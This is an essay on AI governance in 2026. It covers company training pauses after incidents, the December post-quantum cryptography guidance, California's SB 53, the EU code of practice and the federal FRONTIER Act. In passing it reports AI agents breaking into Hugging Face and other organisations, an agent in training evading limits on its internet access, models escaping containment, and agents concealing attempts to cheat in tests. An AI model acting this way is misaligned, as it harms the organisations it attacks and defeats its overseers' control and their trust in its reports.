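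The essay is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February, when the company said that it would not slow down alone. In September, its chief executive asked for arrangements that would let it slow down together with others.

### Did the 2026 pauses follow statements or accidents?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. Much of it was reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

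| Company and date | What had just happened | What the company stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a new model, Astra, showed strong hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks |
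| OpenAI, late September | An agent in training had got around limits on its internet access | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |

Each pause followed an accident at the company that paused. Reports differ on what prompted the last pause. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, but those were also OpenAI's own incidents. The pauses were also narrow, mostly covering the kind of work that had gone wrong, and OpenAI said in September that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

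*Pacing the Frontier* appeared three weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause, so the timing alone doesn't rule out the employees' influence. But the employees hadn't asked for a pause, and when the 2023 letter did ask for one, no company announced one. This suggests that accidents have influenced AI companies far more than statements have.

The invented payoffs help explain why. A statement doesn't change them, but an accident lowers the value of racing for the company that had it, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI had an angry victim and worried customers, and according to Nolan, Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the police. OpenAI also couldn't be sure that the next training run would not end the same way. The harm was easy to trace to a particular company, unlike a skin cancer caused by CFCs.

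Expert advice may still have contributed indirectly to the pauses through the safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to halt development until it has better controls. Several outside safety experts told Fortune in July that the Hugging Face attack might have reached that level. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. A company without written thresholds might have repaired the test environment and carried on.

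Experts and managers are also hard to separate in this case. Pachocki signed the July statement and is among the people who decide what OpenAI trains. If he argued for a pause in August, the accident and his earlier convictions may both have influenced him. Only the companies' internal records could show how much each mattered.

### The cryptography guidance of December 2026

In December 2026, companies responded much faster to an official warning on a narrower subject. Most secure communication on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve some of them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, has therefore published standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers.

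On 30 November, Anthropic announced that one of its models had found a possible way to attack lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. It said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered the company's long-term confidence in one family of these methods. Two days later, three US cybersecurity agencies issued a joint statement, published by the NSA, which protects the government's most sensitive networks. They wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", but that industry and government should upgrade their systems quickly.

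On the same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a two-sentence joint statement. In it, they express strong support for the guidance and for moving to NIST's standards "as soon as possible", and say they are working to help others make the change. The same text appears in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) and OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

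No other expert warning about AI has won such quick and united support from the industry. The conditions resemble those DuPont faced in 1988. An official body had already approved a replacement, and the whole industry was moving at once, so no company would lose customers by going first. Some of the eight also sell the cloud services that other organisations will use to make the change.

It is less clear that the guidance changed anyone's plans. The companies gave no dates for migrating. President Trump had signed an order in June that set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Cloudflare's *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* says that the company had already brought its target forward to 2029 in April, after new research on quantum computers. The agencies also wrote that they had consulted the technology companies in reaching their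 assessment. Some of the eight had therefore probably supplied evidence for the warning and discussed it before endorsing it, which is closer to a joint announcement than to industry deferring to experts.

The warning was confusing, and Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research or something else. If they did mean that research, their advice to adopt the new methods sooner would seem odd, because Anthropic had found a possible weakness in them. But NIST (2026) said the next day that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" in a separate notice to operators of classified and military networks. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity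 experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

Their advice makes sense even though the threat is uncertain. Spies can copy encrypted data today and keep it until they can read it, and the NSA believes they already do. Anyone who waits for proof that the old encryption methods have failed will lose whatever has been copied in the meantime.

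### Do companies issue warnings to get rules they like?

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that a regulation often has two kinds of supporter, those who believe in it and those who profit from it. His example was the American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which suited both Baptists and bootleggers. Critics suspect that AI companies' warnings have a similar double purpose. Strict rules on frontier models might cost a rich company little and keep a new competitor out of the market. If governments slowed all developers at once, the leading company might stay ahead.

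Some evidence supports this suspicion. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in the same month that he incorporated his AI company, xAI, which went on to train large models. Microsoft was among the companies behind the August 2026 letter on cyber defence, which warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios reported. Microsoft sells security software, so it stands to gain if its customers take the warning seriously.

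Lobbying is better evidence than motive because it shows which rules a company will accept. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote in September that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do "the very opposite". He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says, according to Axios, that it is working on safeguards no government yet requires, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. A company might also have honest objections to a particular bill. Still, a company that supports international tools for some future slowdown but opposes an audit next year has chosen the less demanding commitment.

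The suspicion that the warnings are meant to promote the companies explains some of them better than others. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was poor advertising for the company. Many of the 1,386 signatories probably own shares or options in their companies and would lose money if a slowdown made those holdings less valuable. Scientists who work for none of the companies, such as Yoshua Bengio, had been giving similar warnings for years.

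A self-serving warning can still be true. DuPont stood to profit from the end of CFCs, but CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Its interest is a reason to examine the details of the rules it favoured, such as how long its substitutes could stay on the market, because the first substitutes also damaged ozone, though much less. Cigarette makers' interests led them to deny a real danger. Most AI companies have so far preferred to exaggerate their concern or do too little about it, so it is worth comparing their requests to governments with what their lobbyists ask for on each bill.

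## When do regulators act on expert advice about AI?

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on frontier AI that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported. He asked three other experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a milder law that followed much of their advice. The European Union went further and let independent experts write the details of its rules. The US federal government has mostly responded to the same warnings with refusals and voluntary agreements.

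In these cases, regulators used expert advice mainly to design rules they had already decided to make. There is much less evidence that advice has persuaded an unwilling government to regulate.

### Newsom's veto

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 100 million dollars and more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued a company that failed to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage.

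Experts disagreed about the bill, so Newsom could cite a respected scientist in support of either signing or vetoing it. Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it. Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta.

He gave two main reasons for the veto. First, the bill covered only the largest models, which could give people a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. The bill also applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. Second, he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

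Newsom's first reason for the veto is hard to take at face value. The law he signed a year later has the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with large revenues, so it leaves out more developers than SB 1047 did. The burden on companies probably mattered more to him. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Several of them had lobbied against the bill.

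### The working group and the tobacco record

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help the state develop workable rules, along with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had been a prominent opponent of the bill, whereas the 1964 smoking committee had excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. Supporters of SB 1047 had reason to distrust the group, but companies would find it hard to dismiss as alarmist if it recommended regulation.

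The working group published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The group endorsed no particular bill. It was unsure whether the people who feared the most extreme risks were right, but thought inaction would have extremely serious consequences if they were. It also wrote that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since the draft.

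The group cited the tobacco industry, which knew more about its product's dangers than it told the public. It concluded that governments should not rely on companies' own accounts, and should require them to disclose more and let outsiders check what they disclose.

The comparison with tobacco is less apt in one way, because AI companies publish many of the warnings about their own products. But the comparison supports disclosure more strongly for AI than for tobacco. The 1964 committee relied on independent doctors, who could study smokers without the industry's help, but outsiders can't study an unreleased model in the same way. If its developer discloses nothing, there may be no evidence.

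### How much of the advice is in SB 53?

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The table compares it with the working group's advice.

| Subject | Working group, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish more about training data, safety, security, testing and effects after release | Large developers publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer publishes a report with each new model; no duty to disclose training data |
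| Outside testing | Encourage independent evaluation and protect researchers who do it | Large developers state how far they used outside evaluators; no duty to use any, and no protection for researchers |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting contractors as well as employees, and reports of conduct that may not be illegal | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks, including when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
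| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public can report too |
| Companies covered | Don't rely on one crude threshold, and keep thresholds up to date | More than $10^{26}$ operations; most duties only above 500 million dollars in yearly revenue; yearly review of definitions |

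SB 53 follows the group's advice closely on incident reporting and disclosure of safety practices, and least closely on outside testing. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. It omits SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

The bill's earlier versions are better evidence of influence than this resemblance. In February 2025, before the group's first draft, SB 53 covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added the rules on disclosure and incidents, which his office said were based on the group's recommendations. The finished law also names the group in its opening findings, so the link from advice to law is clearer here than for most other texts on AI.

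Safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers were already in Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and he would probably have tried again without the group's report. The group's main contribution was to show which parts of that bill a cautious governor could accept. Newsom had chosen the advisers himself, so he would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on their work.

Wiener's July version also required yearly outside audits from 2030. Legislators dropped this requirement before the final vote, although the working group had favoured independent checks.

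The law's list of critical incidents is also narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophe, but it includes model theft and loss of control only if they lead to injury or death. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if this clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports the panel's finding that OpenAI's agents concealed attempts to cheat in their tests, so the deception category may apply, but a company's lawyers could dispute that.

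### Should lawmakers wait for better evidence?

Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, and colleagues including Li, Cuéllar and Chayes explain the reasoning behind this approach in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). They argue that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should in turn help produce evidence faster. Governments can encourage companies to test models before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats.

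Earlier that year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned that a demand for evidence can become an excuse for delay, as it did for the tobacco industry. They also argued that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose which findings to release, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. If lawmakers set a high standard of proof for every rule, they will tend to neglect the dangers that are hardest to study.

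The two groups agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and his co-authors list 15 goals for regulation that would help governments find and study risks, and many of these goals resemble the measures that Bommasani and his colleagues want. Both groups would support most of SB 53.

Bommasani and colleagues disagree with Casper and colleagues about rules that restrict what companies may do. Bommasani and colleagues stress that a rule made without good evidence can target the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that inaction is also a policy and that nobody asks its supporters for the same level of proof. Their argument is stronger when a harm would arrive before the proof, as in the evidence dilemma. For slower and more visible harms, it is reasonable to require disclosure first, provided that lawmakers return to the subject once the disclosures come in.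 SB 53 requires yearly reviews and reports but can't make the legislature act on them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, five days before the California group published its final report. The bill came too early to draw on that report, though it could have drawn on the group's March draft. The bill's sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, justified it with warnings from scientists and AI companies.

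Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign New York's bill in December 2025 only after changes brought it closer to California's SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days. Hochul said that the law built on California's framework and gave the leading technology states a common standard. The working group may therefore have influenced New York's law through SB 53, even though the bill's sponsors had started without the group's final report. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

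Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law as well. As more states adopt similar rules, a company gains less by resisting any one of them and would gain more from a single federal law.

### How experts wrote the EU's code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves most of the detail on how to do this to a code of practice. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for these models, appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting. Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on successive drafts. The chairs published the final text on 10 July 2025, two months late.

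Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking it. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies, while one that refuses must find another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all three chapters, xAI signed only the one on safety and security, and Meta refused. Few expert texts on AI have influenced company conduct as much as the code, which most of the companies it covers had a legal reason to adopt.

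The safety chapter requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk from their models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if nobody is hurt, so the code covers break-ins more clearly than SB 53 does.

Companies also took part in the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against lobbying, complained that the Commission gave model developers separate workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups attended only larger meetings. Some such access was unavoidable, since developers know best what their tests can measure. But outsiders can't tell which changes between drafts came from good technical advice and which from commercial pressure.

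Parts of the code are still vague. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret just one of the code's commitments, about who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. According to the report, companies have to divide this work into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Its recommendations draw partly on practice in other safety-critical industries.

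The chairs had no say in whether Europe would regulate these models. EU governments had added general-purpose AI to their version of the Act by December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared and before any of the prominent expert letters. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament replied publicly to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They shared some of its concerns, called parts of it alarmist and promised rules for very powerful AI. The letter may have strengthened a plan that was already under way.

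### Has the EU's scientific panel issued an alert?

The AI Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the Commission's AI Office a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or is capable enough to fall under the systemic-risk rules. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

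Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission does not have to act on an alert from its expert panel, and it can open an investigation without one. By contrast, California's Proposition 65 requires the state to list a chemical if IARC gives it a cancer classification. In practice, an alert would still put pressure on officials, who would have trouble explaining why they had ignored a formal warning from their own panel.

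There is no public record of the AI Act's scientific panel sending an alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, lists alerts among the panel's tasks but doesn't mention that the panel has sent any. The Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) doesn't mention any either, although the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, addressed national officials there on 18 November. The panel could have sent one privately, since the Act doesn't require anyone to publish alerts.

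The panel has influenced enforcement less formally. On 9 October, it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Its members then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents. The companies had to say how often their models had escaped containment, whether the escapes had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result.

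The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, two months before it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists the members, at least four of whom (Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald) had chaired or vice-chaired the drafting of the code. Peter Haas would call this an epistemic community, because experts who helped write the rules now advise the officials who enforce them. These experts know what the text was meant to achieve, but they may be slow to notice its flaws.

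### Can the Commission use its powers?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to companies on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers began. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A company can be fined for a misleading answer, but receiving a request doesn't mean the company has broken the law.

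Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* describes the dispute. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, argue it does "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, says it can be enforced from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but it also expects developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, so a court may have to decide which side is right.

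The AI Office has around 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few. It also depends on foreign cooperation, and because of US export controls it took months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing. In November, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders for full enforcement. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU has given experts a larger role than any American government has, but it is not yet clear whether it will overrule a large company on their advice.

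### Washington's refusals

Federal politicians spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing over whether states should be allowed to regulate AI, but none of the following steps repealed California's SB 53. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed an order in December that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President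 or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

The warnings of 2026 didn't change the Trump administration's position. On 21 September, the UN panel warned that existing safeguards were unravelling, and the next day Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Trump has called predictions of AI doom a hoax and rejected new federal rules. He argues that the United States must not lose its lead over China.

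Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more detailed case in an interview in early October (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). He said the people who run AI companies have to accept responsibility for the risks. When the interviewer asked about executives who want regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." He also said Chinese models can be 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones and have no guardrails.

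Bessent is right that companies could do more without a law, but he ignores the disadvantage to a company of slowing down alone. He takes that disadvantage seriously for countries, since he thinks the United States can't slow down unless China does. His complaint about "alarmism without solutions" is fair to the one-sentence statement of 2023 and, in a sense, to the international panels that avoid recommendations, but not to the California working group or the company employees who asked Washington in July to support tools for slowing down.

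The administration does intervene when it sees a threat to national security. It forced Anthropic to disable two of its strongest models in June, before the UN panel had published anything. Developers also let US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, in what TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, calls a voluntary partnership. Officials may object less to controls on AI than to rules that would also bind them.

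### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

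The promise of an auditor is the most interesting part of the accord, because California's legislators had dropped a similar duty a year earlier. The companies probably influenced it more than any panel of scientists did. Dario Amodei had proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies 17 days before the accord, and OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Two signatories had therefore already accepted the idea, and the accord extended a weaker version of it to four that had not.

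The accord's value depends on details that a law would normally settle, such as who pays the auditors, what they may see and whether they publish their findings. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had a published deadline and a clear product, a safety framework, yet eight of the twenty companies still had none at the end of 2025. The accord has no comparable deadline or product by which to judge whether companies have complied.

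### Britain's missing bill

Britain has done more than any other country to produce expert advice on AI. It hosted the first AI safety summit, commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* and runs the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After winning, the new government said in that July's King's Speech, which sets out plans for new laws, that it would seek to legislate.

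More than two years later, the UK government hasn't published a bill. Its update on AI of 7 September 2026 listed no bill for frontier models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

Newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers had postponed Britain's AI bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Britain also wants to attract AI companies, and few of the leading developers are British, so a British law might do little to change how they train their models. The delay can't be due to a lack of advice, or of trust in it, since ministers set up and pay for much of the research themselves. In the theory's terms, the advice was salient, credible and legitimate, but acting on it conflicted with the government's interests. The government's AI institute may also have made a law seem less urgent, because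 companies give it access to their models voluntarily.

### Congress after the midterms

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new members take their seats in January 2027. By early December, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, but more than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to brief Congress quickly when AI systems malfunction. The Senate had also voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on energy permits that would affect data centres, and lawmakers were working on limits on chip exports for the yearly defence bill.

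The most developed proposal on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 23 July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little. The bill would make developers report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In return, states could not impose new duties on developers in the areas the bill covers.

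On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version of the bill that would let stricter state laws stand and replace only weaker ones. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Industry wants a single standard, and Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argues differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed the earlier bill's three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

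Other proposals go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place. Wiener, who won a seat in the House, wants independently verified safety standards, which his own SB 53 lacks.

Any of these bills needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. If every member votes, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a reason to pass a light-touch law that deals with the main concerns without holding back innovation. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which generally favours limited government, but supporters of strict rules would need just as many votes to override a veto.

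### Reports, incidents, lobbying and elections

Legislators often cite experts when they call for action, but they may have already decided to act. In November, Sanders cited Hinton when he called for a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He had introduced his bill two months earlier.

Surveys of officials have similar limits. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected local officials in the spring of 2022, and a similar number a year later, on whether government should regulate AI. Support for regulation rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. ChatGPT and the pause letter both came out between the two surveys, and the extinction statement appeared during the second. Hatz and colleagues consider ChatGPT the most likely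 cause but can't rule out the others. ChatGPT probably influenced officials more than the letter did, because they could try it themselves and most of them never read the letter, though the survey can't confirm this.

Regulators seem to act in response to incidents, and existing laws determine what they can do. The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because their models had broken into other organisations, not because its panel had sent an alert. It could demand answers because the EU had passed the AI Act two years earlier. Members of the US Congress learned of the same break-ins and could hold hearings and draft bills, but they had no comparable law to enforce.

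The effect of lobbying is easiest to see in what is removed from a bill. California's bill lost its audits and New York's lost most of its fines, though no expert panel had advised either change. Company pressure is the most likely explanation, but both governors also had their own reasons to avoid driving companies away. Industry doesn't always win. In May 2026, Schruers' group asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

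In one midterm exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but it is harder to say what they wanted. The question combined two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills or noise rather than rogue AI agents.

The new version of the FRONTIER Act is a useful case because outsiders can compare it with the July text. The election result seems to best explain the change that protects stricter state laws, since Trahan's party no longer needs Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. Trahan also wants companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. Since July, employees of AI companies and then 22 prominent researchers had warned about this practice, so this may be the first time those statements have influenced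 a federal bill. But several Democratic candidates had campaigned on the same danger, and Trahan hasn't said where she got the idea.
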